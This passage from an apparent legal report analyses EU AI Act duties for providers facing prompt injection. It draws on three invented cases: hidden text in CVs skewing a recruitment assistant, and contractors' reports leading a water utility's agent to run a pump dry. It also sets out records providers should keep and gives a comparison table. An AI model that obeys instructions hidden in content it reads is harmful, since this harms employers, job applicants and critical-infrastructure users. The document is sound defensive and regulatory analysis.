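In its guide, AESIA counts attacks by a system's legitimate users as third-party attacks under Article 15. It adds that unauthorised third parties can include people inside an organisation who have unsuitable roles. That reading would support applying Article 15 if an employer's own recruiter manipulated the assistant in case two. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA wrote it before lawmakers adopted the Omnibus. AESIA also refers providers to the security group OWASP's list of the top risks for language models, whose 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first.

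Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act's treatment of agents. They find that it contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. They also consider Article 15's list of vulnerabilities poorly suited to agents, though Article 9 partly fills the gap. Cases two and three support the point about Article 9, because the strongest criticism of both firms is based on its rule that providers must first reduce risks through design.

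They also argue that the Act assumes companies have clearly separate roles, and that agents make those roles harder to keep separate. In case three, the water company knows what happened to the pumps, the software firm can see which commands the agent sent, and the developer may have a record of what the model read. None of the three can explain the outage alone, but each has its own deadline.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites research that found existing defences can't provide high trustworthiness, high usefulness and fast responses all at once. A provider could cite this finding to explain why it accepted some remaining risk. That explanation would be weak in the cases above, where simple code could have removed invisible text or stopped a dry pump with almost no loss of usefulness.

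### The records a provider would need

A provider that could not prevent an injection may still have complied with the Act, but it must be able to show why its choices were reasonable at the time. Records written after the attack will be much less convincing.

It should start with a **threat model**, a document that sets out who might attack the system, how, and what they could achieve. AESIA recommends listing everything that needs protection, everyone with access to it, the known weaknesses, and the safeguard against each. For prompt injection, the provider should also list every source of text the model reads. With that list, the software firm in case three might have noticed that the agent controlling the pumps also read contractors' reports.

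The **test results** should list the attacks, their success rate, the version tested and the tools it could use. In case two, a reader can't tell from "50 attacks, none successful" whether any of the 50 used hidden text. The provider must also be able to show that it set the acceptable rate before the tests, as Article 9 requires.

A record of **permission limits** should list what the system can read, change and send, and state whether each limit is enforced by ordinary code or only by an instruction to the model. It should also explain why the provider rejected stricter limits. The provider may have good reasons, since an email assistant needs to send email to be useful. The software firm in case one could have let its assistant write to known contacts and required approval for messages to anyone else.

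The Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify any log fields for an agent's tool calls, what it writes to its memory, or tasks it passes to other agents. They recommend keeping message histories, a list of connected systems and a record of each step the agent took. An injected instruction can also stay in an agent's memory for longer than six months. If an attacker plants one in January and it takes effect in September, the log that shows where it came from may already have been deleted.

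Accurate times matter because some deadlines are counted in hours. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the clocks of connected systems may show different times. The company should also record when each person learned of the incident and what they knew.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes making selected logs tamper-evident. A company can compute a short digital fingerprint of each log and store it where nobody can change it unnoticed. If someone later edits the log, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored one. These logs can help show when the company detected an incident and what evidence it had at each reporting stage, but the fingerprints don't show that the logs were complete to begin with or that the company had to report the incident.

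Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, because an email agent's history contains private correspondence. Experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried that incident reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting systems. A provider should restrict access to its logs, delete what it no longer needs, and leave private content out of reports where a description is enough.

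If a company decides not to report, it should write down the reasons and the date. In case two, a short note on why the firm saw no discrimination on 12 March would help explain why it reported only after the analysis on 16 March.

### The three cases side by side

In the table, "settled" means the wording of the law gives the answer on the invented facts. "Guidance" means a non-binding document supports the answer, and "open" means a court could reasonably decide either way.

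| Question | Case one: office assistant | Case two: recruitment assistant | Case three: water company's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system's provider have to manage risks and secure it (Articles 9 and 15)? | No (settled) | Yes (settled) | Yes, as a safety component (guidance) |
| Did it do enough? | No such duty under the AI Act (settled) | Probably not, as it passed on invisible text (guidance) | Probably not, as nothing stopped a dry pump (open) |
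| Did the model's developer have to test for this injection (Article 55)? | Only for attacks large enough to pose a systemic risk (open) | Probably not (open) | Probably, given the risk to infrastructure (guidance) |
| Must the system's provider correct the system (Article 20)? | No (settled) | Yes (settled); it may also have to inform the authority (open) | Yes, and inform the authority (settled) |
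| Must the system's provider report a serious incident (Article 73)? | No (settled) | Probably not, unless a group such as women lost out (open) | Probably yes (guidance on the harm; open on the exception) |
| Must the developer report one (Article 55)? | Probably not for one company (open) | Only if someone infringed fundamental-rights obligations (open) | Probably yes (guidance) |
| Which other laws require a report? | GDPR (settled); Cyber Resilience Act (guidance) | Probably none, because nobody stole data and the product runs in a browser (guidance) | NIS2 (settled); Cyber Resilience Act (guidance) |
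| Which records matter most? | Limits on files and recipients; log of what the assistant sent | Tests with hidden text; stored CVs and rankings | Threat model for contractors' reports; log of commands to the pumps |
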